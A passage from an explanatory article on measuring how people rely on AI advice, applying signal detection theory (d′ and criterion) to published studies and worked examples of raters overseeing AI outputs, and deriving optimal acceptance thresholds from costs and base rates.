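Schoeffer and colleagues also show that two interventions can have the same effect on accuracy for opposite reasons. In their invented example, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow half of its recommendations at random, which makes them 50% accurate. One explanation leads them to follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, including all the wrong ones. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%.

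*Complementarity* means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone or, in a stricter version, than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues use the stricter version as their definition of appropriate reliance. Whether a rater achieves complementarity depends on the criterion as well as on discrimination. The imaginary rater falls short of the assistant's 80% accuracy in the first three columns and achieves complementarity only in the fourth, with 80.8% accuracy, while accepting 69% of the wrong advice.

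Too little agreement can also rule out complementarity. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a team cannot beat an AI with accuracy p if the person agrees with less than 2p − 1 of its recommendations. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 80%. A person who agrees less often rejects so much correct advice that catching every error wouldn't make up for it.

Small studies can show complementarity by luck. If an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person follows seven of its recommendations at random, the person has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI. More cases do not necessarily reduce this chance if people nearly always agree with the AI. With 100 cases, an AI that is right 60% of the time, and a person who agrees with it 95% of the time, the chance is about 31%, because the person overrides only five recommendations and can easily be right on three of them.

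Schoeffer and colleagues propose a separate score for the quality of reliance, Q. It scales a person's accuracy from 0, the lowest possible given how often they agree with the AI, to 1, the highest. They present Q as a measure of how well people distinguish correct from wrong recommendations. For the imaginary rater, Q is 0.84, 0.69, 0.50 and 0.54 across the four columns, although that ability is the same in all four.

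The definition explains why. When agreement lies between 1 − p and p, Q is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects, or 1 − F, where F is the over-reliance rate. When agreement is above p, as in the last column, Q becomes the share of the person's rejections that are correct. An intervention that moves people across that boundary therefore changes what Q measures. Q is useful for comparing people who agree with the same AI equally often, which is how Schoeffer and colleagues define it, but comparing people who agree at different rates mixes discrimination with the criterion.

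Their paper also contains a simple way to recover both quantities. Agreement and accuracy each mix them, but a study that reports the two together, along with the AI's accuracy, has given enough information to separate them:

$$H = \frac{\text{accuracy} + A + p - 1}{2p}, \qquad F = \frac{A - pH}{1 - p}.$$

Schoeffer and colleagues apply the equivalent equations to one of their earlier experiments, in which explanations highlighted either gendered features or features relevant to the task. Calculated from their published results, d′ is about 0.43 without explanations, 0.37 with gendered features highlighted and 0.28 with task-relevant features highlighted. The criterion is −0.22, −0.14 and −0.26 respectively. People rejected slightly more advice when gendered features were highlighted, but there is no sign that they got better at choosing which advice to reject. The same calculation would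 be possible for many published studies that never mention signal detection theory.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues designed RAIR and RSR to count only cases in which the person's initial answer differs from the AI's advice, because when the two already match, the agreement may be a coincidence. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of counted cases with correct advice in which the person switches to it. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of counted cases with wrong advice in which the person keeps their initial, correct answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four outcomes to study advice with systematic errors.

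Since RAIR is the hit rate for switching, RSR is one minus the false-alarm rate, and z(1 − P) = −z(P), the usual formulas become

$$d' = z(\text{RAIR}) + z(\text{RSR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{RAIR}) - z(\text{RSR})].$$

RAIR and RSR together therefore give a single point on an ROC graph. Schemmer and colleagues plot RAIR on the horizontal axis and RSR on the vertical axis, which is the ROC graph rotated 90 degrees clockwise. Perfect reliance is in the top right corner, and people who switch at random fall on the diagonal where RAIR and RSR add up to 100%.

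RAIR and RSR each change with the criterion. A person who never switches has an RSR of 100%, and one who always switches has a RAIR of 100%. The average of the two metrics is better because it is 50% for both of these people and for anyone else who switches at random. But like H − F, it still changes with the criterion, falling from 69% to 62% between the second and last columns. It is also 67% both for a rater who is reluctant to switch and for one who is fairly ready to, so it doesn't reflect the difference in their criteria.

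Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to test their metrics and later excluded one. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw a prediction from a machine-learning model, and could then change their answers. For half the participants, the interface also highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction. The model was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose each person's 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half.

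| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| d′ | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| c | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The d′ and c values are approximate because they are calculated from group averages. In the advice-only group, people turned down wrong advice 71.9% of the time (the RSR) and correct advice 70.4% of the time, which gives a d′ of only 0.04. Their high RSR therefore reflects unwillingness to follow advice much more than an ability to tell good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that people could differentiate wrong advice to a high degree.

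The effect of highlighting is harder to interpret. RAIR rose by 9 points, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and RSR fell by 2 points, which was not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can't simply have relied on the AI more often, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. If only the criterion had moved, RSR would have been about 63%. It was 69.5%, which supports their view that people became more selective.

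However, the standard error of each rate was about 3 points, and the estimated rise in d′ of 0.18 has a standard error of roughly 0.17 if we treat the four rates as independent. The criterion probably moved towards accepting advice, but the results are compatible with both a real improvement in discrimination and none. The drop in RSR was not statistically significant, but that is only weak evidence that RSR didn't drop.

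Campagner and colleagues correctly object that RAIR and RSR give less precise estimates because they use only part of the data, but the cases left out contain no information about switching. Schemmer and colleagues define the combined measure, "appropriateness of reliance", as the pair of RAIR and RSR, and treat a score of 1 on both as an ideal that people will probably never reach. Campagner and colleagues dismiss this measure as uninformative because they take it to be a single value that can only be 0 or 1. An evaluator who reports both RAIR and RSR can still calculate d′ and c from them.

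### Metrics of influence

Campagner and colleagues want to measure *influence*, or how much the AI's output changes people's decisions or confidence. Their *influence index* is the chance-corrected agreement between people's final answers and the AI's, minus the same figure for their first answers. It was 0.27 in the X-ray study, 0.18 in a study of heart traces, 0.13 in the endoscopy study and zero in the MRI study.

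The correction for chance removes the agreement we would expect from two unrelated sets of answers, but not the effect of indiscriminate switching. The coin-tossing rater from the previous section, who adopted the assistant's verdict on a random half of the outputs, raises agreement with the assistant from 64% to 82%. With equal numbers of each verdict, chance agreement is 50%, so the corrected figures are 0.28 and 0.64, and the influence index is 0.36. That is higher than in any of the four medical studies, even though this rater switches at random. The index is a good measure of whether the AI had an effect, but as Campagner and colleagues acknowledge, it counts moves towards correct and incorrect advice alike.

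They intend a second metric, *appropriate influence*, to measure the quality of the effect. It compares the share of cases in which people responded well to the advice with the share that would result if the person and the AI decided independently. Good responses include switching to a correct answer and resisting a wrong one. When the person initially agreed with the AI, they also include becoming more confident after the AI confirmed a correct answer, or less confident after it repeated a wrong one.

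In the X-ray study, the odds of a correct answer doubled with the AI's help, yet appropriate influence was −0.22, which means that people responded worse than chance. One likely reason is that someone who was already sure and agrees with a correct AI gets no credit, because their confidence can't rise. Appropriate influence combines switching, resistance and changes in confidence, so it can change when any of them does, and it can't replace separate estimates of d′ and c.

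### Calculating item-level d′ separately for correct and incorrect prompts

d′ can still depend on the criterion if the analyst groups the cases in certain ways. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had volunteers with no medical training search mammograms on which a computer marked suspicious areas with a red box. Each of the two experiments had 20 participants, who first practised recognising the cancers. In each condition they saw 1,000 images, of which 100 contained a cancer. In those 100, the box surrounded the cancer in 60, marked a different place in 20 and was missing in 20. A box also appeared on 225 of the 900 images without cancer.

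Kunar calculated item-level d′ separately for correct prompts, incorrect prompts and cancers with no prompt. In both experiments, d′ was highest when prompts were correct and lowest when they were incorrect. Kunar concluded that a correct prompt makes people better at distinguishing cancer from non-cancer.

Plain compliance could produce much the same pattern. Take a simpler computer that labels each image "cancer" or "no cancer", and a viewer whose own discrimination is d. The viewer learns nothing from the label about what to look for. The label "cancer" only lowers the viewer's threshold for reporting one by an amount b, and "no cancer" raises it by b. When the labels are correct, every image with a cancer has the lower threshold and every image without one has the higher threshold. This gives

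$$d'_{\text{correct}} = z(H) - z(F) = (d/2 + b) - (-d/2 - b) = d + 2b.$$

When the labels are wrong, the thresholds are swapped and the measured d′ is d − 2b. If d is 1 and b is 0.5, the analyst finds a d′ of 2 with correct labels and 0 with wrong ones. The viewer saw the images equally well in both cases, but these results make it look as though correct labels doubled the viewer's ability and wrong labels eliminated it.

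Grouping images by whether the label is correct is misleading because correctness depends on whether the image shows cancer. Among the correctly labelled images, the label alone separates cancers from non-cancers perfectly, so a viewer who relies on it at all will seem to discriminate better. The analyst should instead group images by the label the viewer saw. The viewer applies the same lowered threshold to every image labelled "cancer", whether or not the label is right, so d′ within that group equals d. In this simple model, the average of the d′ values for correctly and incorrectly labelled images is also d, and a quarter of the difference between them is b, the viewer's willingness to follow the label.

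Kunar's boxes were more complicated than these labels, because a misplaced box on an image with cancer still suggests that cancer is present. Suppose the analyst compares cancers inside a box with cancer-free images that had no box, and cancers outside a box with cancer-free images that had one. Compliance alone would then raise d′ for correct prompts but leave it equal for incorrect and missing prompts. In the experiments, d′ was lower for incorrect prompts than for missing ones, perhaps because the box drew attention away from the cancer.

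There is also direct evidence that the boxes helped people look in the right place. Participants missed fewer cancers when the box surrounded the cancer than when it marked another spot, although both boxes gave the same hint that a cancer was present. Kunar had chosen cancers that were easy to recognise once someone looked at them. So a well-placed box probably improved detection, but the higher d′ for correct prompts doesn't measure by how much, because part of that difference would appear even if the boxes had only made people more willing to say yes.

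### Trust questionnaires

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the AI. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, five used a standard questionnaire on trust in automation and four asked about perceived trust in some other way. Trust is an attitude toward the system as a whole, whereas reliance is what someone does in a particular case. A person can trust a system but override it on a question they know well, or distrust it but follow it because they have no time to check.

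A questionnaire score has no formula in terms of H and F, so the table can't show how it would change. A trust score may change with the criterion, since people who trust an adviser have a reason to accept its advice on weaker evidence, but it doesn't always change when reliance does. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust was nearly the same in the group that saw only the advice (4.45 out of 7) and the group that also saw highlighted words (4.40), while RAIR differed by 9 points. Raees and Papangelis add that people may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. A trust score can help explain why a criterion moved, but an evaluator still has to measure what people did.

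### The case for counting errors

The simple metrics are defensible because they count the harm that occurs. If a reviewer approves a dangerous output because an assistant called it safe, the consequences are the same whether the reviewer couldn't see the problem or didn't look hard enough. Anyone deciding whether an oversight system is acceptable needs to know how often this happens. The over-reliance rate measures this directly, without assuming normal distributions.

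For this purpose, the rate should be reported with the number of times the advice is wrong. In 1,000 cases, the imaginary rater follows wrong advice about 32 times at a criterion of +0.5 and 138 times at −1. An organisation that can tolerate at most 50 such errors has to reject the second arrangement, even though the rater tells correct advice from wrong advice equally well in both. It would also want to know that the rater turns down correct advice 400 times in the first arrangement and 53 times in the second.

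The organisation can't tell from an over-reliance rate what to do next. If discrimination is good and the criterion is too low, it can ask reviewers to demand more evidence, and over-reliance will fall with only a modest increase in rejected good advice. If discrimination is close to zero, as it was among the people judging hotel reviews without highlighted words, the same instruction makes reviewers reject good and bad advice almost equally often. Guo and colleagues' reliance loss and discrimination loss measure these two problems separately.

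## How much reliance is appropriate: costs, base rates and the best threshold

An organisation that knows its raters follow half of the wrong advice still has to decide whether half is too much. Raters who discriminate imperfectly can follow wrong advice less often only by rejecting more good advice, so zero is rarely the right target. The best threshold for accepting advice depends on how well the rater discriminates, how harmful each kind of error is, and how often the advice is wrong. For a rater who discriminates poorly, the best threshold can mean following most of the wrong advice.

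### The best criterion for a given rater

Suppose a rater is deciding whether to agree with a piece of advice. Some evidence is more likely to turn up when the advice is correct than when it is wrong, and the *likelihood ratio* is the number of times more likely it is. Let q be the share of advice that is correct. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that this particular piece of advice is correct are the likelihood ratio times q/(1 − q). Agreeing has the lower expected cost when those odds exceed the cost of following wrong advice divided by the cost of rejecting correct advice. So the rater should agree whenever the likelihood ratio is above

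$$\beta^* = \frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{\text{cost of following wrong advice}}{\text{cost of rejecting correct advice}}.$$

The first factor is the odds, before the rater looks at the case, that the advice is wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* has a fuller version for people who check AI-assisted work, in which each cost also includes the value of the correct decision the rater didn't make.

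To turn β* into a criterion, put the two bell curves at −d′/2 and +d′/2. At a point x on the axis, the height of the right-hand curve divided by the height of the left-hand one is

$$\frac{e^{-(x-d'/2)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+d'/2)^2/2}} = e^{d'x}.$$

At the threshold c the likelihood ratio is therefore e to the power d′c. Setting this equal to β* gives

$$c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}.$$

The imaginary rater from the previous section has a d′ of 1 and an assistant that is right 80% of the time. If the two errors are equally bad, β* is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and c* is −1.39. At that criterion, the rater follows 97% of the correct advice and 81% of the wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, the rater rejects about 24 pieces of correct advice and catches about 38 of the 200 wrong ones, which makes 14 fewer errors than agreeing with everything. No other criterion produces fewer errors at this level of discrimination.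 A neutral criterion would cut the over-reliance rate from 81% to 31%, but it would raise total errors from 186 to 309.

If following wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting correct advice, β* is 1, so the neutral criterion becomes the best. The rater should then follow 69% of the correct advice and 31% of the wrong advice. The table gives the best rates for other levels of discrimination, still for advice that is right 80% of the time.

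| d′ | Equal costs: correct advice followed | Equal costs: wrong advice followed | Fourfold cost: correct advice followed | Fourfold cost: wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 99% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 97% | 81% | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 95% | 38% | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 15% | 93% | 7% |

When both kinds of error are equally bad, the over-reliance rate falls from 99% in the table's first row to 15% in its last, even though every rater uses the best criterion available to them. A high over-reliance rate can therefore be a sensible response to weak discrimination, and telling such raters to be more sceptical would add to their errors.

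Appropriate reliance therefore consists of good discrimination and a criterion close to c*. A rater relies too much if c is below c*, and too little if c is above it. This differs from the usual definition, which Guo and colleagues describe as accepting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Under that definition, every rater who makes mistakes is relying inappropriately, even if they make the best possible use of the information they have.

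Guo and colleagues also point out that the usual definition leads to contradictions. When a person with AI advice does better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, the result looks like under-reliance. Yet in several such experiments, researchers found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. The formula shows how both can be true. If the imaginary rater's criterion is −0.8, then in 1,000 cases the rater follows wrong advice 124 times and rejects correct advice 77 times. The rater is right 79.9% of the time, just short of the assistant's 80%. Most of the errors come from following wrong advice, but the rater should still follow more advice if both kinds of error are equally bad, because −0.8 is above the best criterion for that case, −1.39.

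The base rate in the formula must come from the same cases the analyst counts. An assistant is right less often when the rater's first answer differs from its own, because when two reasonably good judges agree, both are more likely to be right. The coin-tossing rater's assistant was right on 85% of all outputs, but on only 510 of the 720 outputs where the rater first disagreed, or 71%. With equal costs, β* is 0.18 for the full set and 0.41 for the disagreements. An analyst who applied the 85% figure to decisions about switching would set too lenient a standard.

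### One threshold after a flag, another after a clearance

The advice-level formula has a single cost for following wrong advice, but a rater who checks outputs can let a flaw through when the assistant wrongly clears an output, or waste good work when it wrongly flags one. These errors are rarely equally harmful, so the solution is to return to the item level, where "yes" means rejecting the output, and give the rater two thresholds. The rater demands less evidence of a flaw after the AI has flagged the output, and more after the AI has cleared it. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this in 1985 as the "contingent criterion" model of computer-assisted detection.

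Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, derive the best positions. Let h be the share of flawed outputs that the AI flags and f the share of sound outputs that it flags. A flag multiplies the odds that the output is flawed by h/f, and a clearance multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f). The rater needs correspondingly less or more evidence than without the AI, so that

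$$\ln \beta^*_{\text{flag}} = \ln \beta^*_{\text{alone}} - \ln\frac{h}{f}, \qquad \ln \beta^*_{\text{clear}} = \ln \beta^*_{\text{alone}} + \ln\frac{1-f}{1-h}.$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the best gap,

$$\ln \beta^*_{\text{clear}} - \ln \beta^*_{\text{flag}} = \ln \frac{h(1-f)}{f(1-h)}.$$

The distance between the two thresholds depends only on how good the AI is, because the costs and the base rate of flaws cancel out. They still determine where the pair sits. On the scale of c, the distance is divided by the rater's own d′, so a rater who is worse at detecting flaws unaided should shift their threshold further in response to the AI.

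The actual gap measures the weight a rater gives to the AI. It is zero for a rater who ignores the AI and infinite for one who copies it. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, adapted here to checking outputs, half of the outputs are flawed, and missing a flaw costs twice as much as rejecting a sound output. The rater and the AI both have a d′ of 1. The AI flags 79% of the flawed outputs and 42% of the sound ones.

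| | Best c | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | −0.69 | 88% | 58% |
| After the AI flags the output | −1.32 | 97% | 79% |
| After the AI clears the output | +0.31 | 57% | 21% |
| With the AI, all outputs | | 88% | 45% |

The rater catches the same share of flaws as before but rejects far fewer sound outputs, and item-level d′ rises from 1 to 1.30. This ideal rater still follows 79% of the AI's wrong flags and 43% of its wrong clearances. The two over-reliance rates differ because missing a flaw is worse than rejecting a sound output. An evaluator might conclude from the 79% alone that the rater was far too trusting, but judge the same rater less harshly from the 43% alone.

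Automation researchers call a person's response to an alarm *compliance*, and the response to a report that all is well *reliance*, in this narrower sense. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured the gap in an experiment with 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality inspectors who judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items were taller on average, and the researchers controlled each group's d′ by changing how much the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed a simulated classifier's verdict. Four items in ten were defective, and accepting a defective item lost more points than rejecting an intact one. With this base rate and these payoffs, β* without the classifier is exactly 1.

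| Student's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Best gap in c | Observed gap | Best combined d′ | Observed combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students gave the classifier too little weight in three of the four conditions, most of all when it was much better than they were. In that case, their combined d′ was 2.0, and they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the classifier. Douer and Meyer attribute the underweighting to students overestimating their own ability.

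Earlier experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review found much the same. People adjust their criterion less than they should when base rates, costs or the quality of an aid change, a tendency psychologists call "sluggish beta". They give too little weight to good aids, and some weight even to aids that are no better than chance. Ignoring a poor aid does very little harm, but trusting it too much can leave a person worse off than working alone. When an aid is much better than its user, trusting it too little does more harm than trusting it too much.

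The gap also doesn't show the AI's own threshold. In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer used a classifier that was as good as their better one (d′ of 2.3) but so cautious that it flagged 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the intact ones. By the formulas above, its flags should lower the user's ln β by only about 0.4, while its clearances should raise it by about 4.5. The right response to such an assistant is to trust its clearances almost completely and give its flags little weight.

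Meyer and Kuchar's model assumes that the AI's errors and the rater's are independent, given whether the output is actually flawed. If both tend to miss the same flaws, the AI's verdict partly repeats what the rater already knows, and it usually deserves less weight than the formula gives it. The model also assumes that a flag does not change how well the rater can tell flawed outputs from sound ones. One earlier experiment suggested that people may discriminate differently after an alert, perhaps because they look harder. An analyst can allow for this by estimating d′ separately for flagged and cleared outputs.

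### Measuring reliance in payoffs

Guo and colleagues answer the same question without bell curves, treating the AI and the person's own first judgement as two advisers. Suppose a rater checks 1,000 outputs and earns a point for every correct rating. The rater's first answer matches the assistant's on 800 outputs, and both are right on 700 of those. They disagree on the other 200. Of these disputes, 100 are about public facts, and the assistant is right on 90 of them. The other 100 are about the context of the conversation, and the assistant is right on 30. The rater follows the assistant on 90 of the disputes about facts and 50 of those about context, chosen at random within each kind.

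| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements on which the rater chooses the AI's answer | 70% |
| Rational baseline | Payoff from always using the better adviser, here the AI | 820 |
| Rational benchmark | Payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers | 860 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Payoff of an ideal decision-maker held to the rater's reliance level | 844 |
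| Behavioural performance | Payoff the rater actually earned | 832 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the assistant on every factual dispute and on none about context. Guo and colleagues call the resulting share, 50% of the disagreements, the *appropriate reliance level*. The decision-maker in the mis-reliant benchmark has to follow the assistant on 70% of the disagreements, and so follows it on all 100 factual disputes and 40 of the 100 about context.

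The benchmark exceeds the baseline by 40 points, the most that combining the two advisers could add. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of this amount. *Reliance loss* is the benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, here 16/40, or 0.40. *Discrimination loss* is the mis-reliant benchmark minus the rater's own payoff, here 12/40, or 0.30. The rater achieves complementarity by beating the baseline by 12 points, but this is only 30% of the possible gain.

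In a real study, the hard part is estimating what the ideal decision-maker could have known. If every case is a different text, an algorithm that learns the best choice for each one is learning the right answers in hindsight. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting benchmark as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and check on held-out data that the groups aren't too fine. They use resampling to show the uncertainty.

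They then reanalysed three published experiments, mainly with the upper bound, and found the same broad patterns with grouped cases. They show the losses in plots and describe their relative size. In the first experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive under five kinds of AI assistance. The AI alone did better than people with its help in almost every condition, and even the rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI alone. People's own judgements added so little information to the AI's that the experiment was poorly suited to detecting complementarity.

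Bansal and colleagues had made their AI about as accurate as their participants, which left more to gain from combining the two. Participants answered law-school admission questions with four options each, either without explanations or with one of three types. They did better with the AI than either did alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirm that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but the reliance loss was very small in all four conditions. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. People followed the AI at close to the right rate but on the wrong questions, so reducing their general trust in it would have achieved little.

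Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's prediction with the question, and another answered before seeing it and then revised. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first apparently brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal but didn't help people choose when to rely on the AI.

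### Where the two approaches disagree

Guo and colleagues' losses can point to a different cause of failure than d′ and c do. One example is a rater of the same 1,000 outputs who can't tell a factual dispute from one about context and therefore follows the assistant on a random share of the disagreements.

| Share of disagreements on which the rater follows the assistant | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
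|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings | 800 | 808 | 816 | 820 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| d′ on first disagreements | 0 | 0 | 0 | None (H = F = 1) |

This rater's best policy is to follow the assistant every time, which earns 820 points. Guo and colleagues' method then attributes the whole shortfall to reliance and none to discrimination, although the rater's only problem is that they can't tell the cases apart. If a designer responded by lowering reliance to the "appropriate" 50%, the rater would lose another 20 points. The 50% standard is for a decision-maker who can tell the cases apart, whereas c* is based on the rater's actual discrimination.

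Discrimination loss also falls from 1.50 to 0 across the table while the rater's ability stays at zero, because someone who follows nearly all advice has few choices left to get wrong. This affects one of the findings about hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues report that telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, with a similar reliance loss. They infer that the accuracy figure helped people tell where the AI was better. But the figure is the same for every review. People who saw it also accepted the AI's advice at the highest rate in the original study, so at least part of the smaller loss could have come from following more advice.

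The bell-curve assumption behind d′ can also mislead. On the first disagreements, the ideal decision-maker who follows the assistant 50% of the time has a d′ of 1.82, and the one required to follow it 70% of the time has a d′ of 1.10, although both distinguish the two kinds of dispute perfectly. d′ drops because there are only two kinds of dispute, so the real ROC curve consists of straight lines. Guo and colleagues' method assumes nothing about the curve's shape and correctly gives both decision-makers a discrimination loss of zero.

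The two methods also require different data. An analyst can calculate advice-level d′ and c from the final ratings, the advice and a reference label, and needs error costs only to judge whether c is well placed. The unaided baseline can come from other people. Guo and colleagues' method requires a payoff for every outcome, the person's own recommendation on each case, and a description of the cases rich enough to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could do with it. It limits the final decision to one of the two recommendations, so it doesn't yet cover numerical estimates that fall in between. But the payoffs show how much a failure matters. For example, a low d′ matters little if the assistant is so good that no one could improve on it.

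For most oversight evaluations, d′ and c are the better starting point because they still describe the rater when costs or base rates change. Where payoffs are known, Guo and colleagues' rational baseline and benchmark are also useful because they show how much there was to gain.

### What the AI's confidence allows

A rater can discriminate only with the evidence available, which comes partly from the case and partly from the assistant, for instance from its stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, study the AI's *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measure it as the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, or as the AUC, the area under an ROC curve in which the signal is a correct answer by the AI. The AUC is 0.5 if the confidence is useless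 and 1 if the separation is perfect.

Metacognitive sensitivity differs from *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the rater decide which answers to reject. Developers can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores, but this doesn't improve sensitivity because it leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged.

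Li and Steyvers derive a switch point, the level of AI confidence above which a person should take the AI's answer over their own. It is the best threshold from the start of this section in another form. With equal costs, a person should switch when the likelihood ratio of the AI's confidence exceeds

$$\beta^* = \text{odds that the AI is wrong} \times \text{odds that the person is right}.$$

They tested the idea on 110 people recruited online. Each watched 100 short animations of coloured dots, said which of four colours was most common, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. Participants learned the correct answer after every trial. The researchers gave each group an AI with a different combination of accuracy and sensitivity. The last column of the table shows what Li and Steyvers's formula predicts for an ideal decision-maker who has the same initial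 accuracy as the group but cannot tell which of their own answers are more likely to be right.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Predicted for an ideal decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

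People came close to the ideal in every group. With the same AI accuracy, their final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as the AI's confidence became more informative. The AI in the last row was less accurate than the others, but people using it did as well as the best group. An evaluator who compared the first and fourth rows without knowing about the AIs' confidence might conclude that the fourth group had better judgement, but the difference came from the AIs the groups were given.

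Confidence scores with an AUC of 0.99 are unusual, and counting dots is simpler than checking a long argument. The principle still matters for oversight, because a low d′ may be due to the assistant rather than the rater. Suppose the imaginary rater, whose own evidence gives a d′ of 1, also sees confidence scores with an AUC of 0.76, which corresponds to a d′ of 1. If the two sources are independent, the best combined d′ is the square root of 1² + 1², or 1.41. If the advice is right 80% of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, the over-reliance rate at the best threshold then falls from 81% to 61%, and accuracy rises from 81% to 84%. The rater can't make this improvement if the assistant shows only its verdict.

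### When nobody knows the costs or the base rate

All of these calculations need numbers that overseers rarely have. Nobody can say with confidence how many harmless outputs are worth blocking to stop a single dangerous one, and the share of wrong advice changes whenever the assistant, its users or the task changes, so it is hard to know whether a criterion is well placed. Discrimination is easier to judge because d′ can be calculated without deciding how bad each kind of error is.

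Evaluators can also make some comparisons without knowing the costs. If people with an assistant catch more flawed outputs and reject fewer sound ones than they did alone, they have improved, regardless of what each error costs or how common flaws are. When one rate improves and the other gets worse, the evaluator can calculate the cost ratio at which the two arrangements are equally good. For example, take Anita and Bob, the two raters with equal discrimination. With 200 inaccurate sentences in 1,000, Bob misses 44 more of them than Anita and wrongly rejects 168 fewer accurate ones. Anita's criterion is better if a miss costs more than 168/44, or 3.8, times as much as a false alarm. Managers who can't agree on an exact ratio may well agree that it is above 3.8. But if 800 of the sentences are inaccurate, the break-even ratio drops to 0.24, so they need at least a rough idea of the base rate.

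The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out what costs would justify a rater's behaviour. The likelihood ratio at the rater's threshold is e to the power d′c, and dividing it by the odds that the advice is wrong gives the implied cost ratio. At a criterion of +0.5, the imaginary rater acts as though following wrong advice were 6.6 times as costly as rejecting correct advice. At −1, the implied ratio is 1.5. An organisation can then ask whether either ratio is believable. The method works poorly when d′ is close to zero, because the implied ratio is then nearly the same at every criterion.

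An implied ratio that looks absurd may reflect a mistaken belief about the base rate rather than strange values. Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review model was normally right 86% of the time, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong on half. Someone with a d′ of 1 who expected 86% and weighed errors equally would set a criterion of −1.8 and follow 91% of the wrong advice. That policy would be right for the model's normal accuracy but would look like gross over-reliance in this sample. According to *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), researchers can attribute poor performance to bias only if the experiment gave participants the information they needed to work out the best decision. In a study of reliance, that includes how often the advice is wrong and what each error costs.

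The remedy also depends on the cause. Guo and colleagues suggest telling people the AI's accuracy on held-out data if they misjudge how often it is right. If people know the accuracy but don't act on it, better incentives or an interface that makes them stop and think may help more.

Base rates that shift after deployment are harder to handle, because the best criterion for a good assistant is a poor one if the assistant deteriorates. With advice that is right 80% of the time, the imaginary rater does best with a criterion of −1.39 and is right in 81% of cases. If the assistant's accuracy falls to 50% and the rater doesn't adjust, the rater's accuracy falls to 58%. A neutral criterion of zero would give 69% in both situations, because the rater would handle correct and wrong advice equally well. Compared with −1.39, it would lower the rater's accuracy by 12 percentage points while the assistant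 is good and raise it by 11 when the assistant is bad. The case for leniency grows stronger as assistants improve. If advice is right 95% of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy at a d′ of 1 is to follow more than 99% of the wrong advice. A rater who does so offers almost no protection if the assistant later fails, and because people are slow to move their criterion, they may not notice in time.

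## Designing a study that can estimate both quantities

To estimate an advice-level d′ and c, researchers need aided ratings of items where the advice was correct and items where it was wrong, plus unaided ratings of both. This is difficult with a good assistant because it gives little wrong advice. Researchers can add errors, but raters may then use a different criterion than they would in practice.

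### Finding out what people think without the advice

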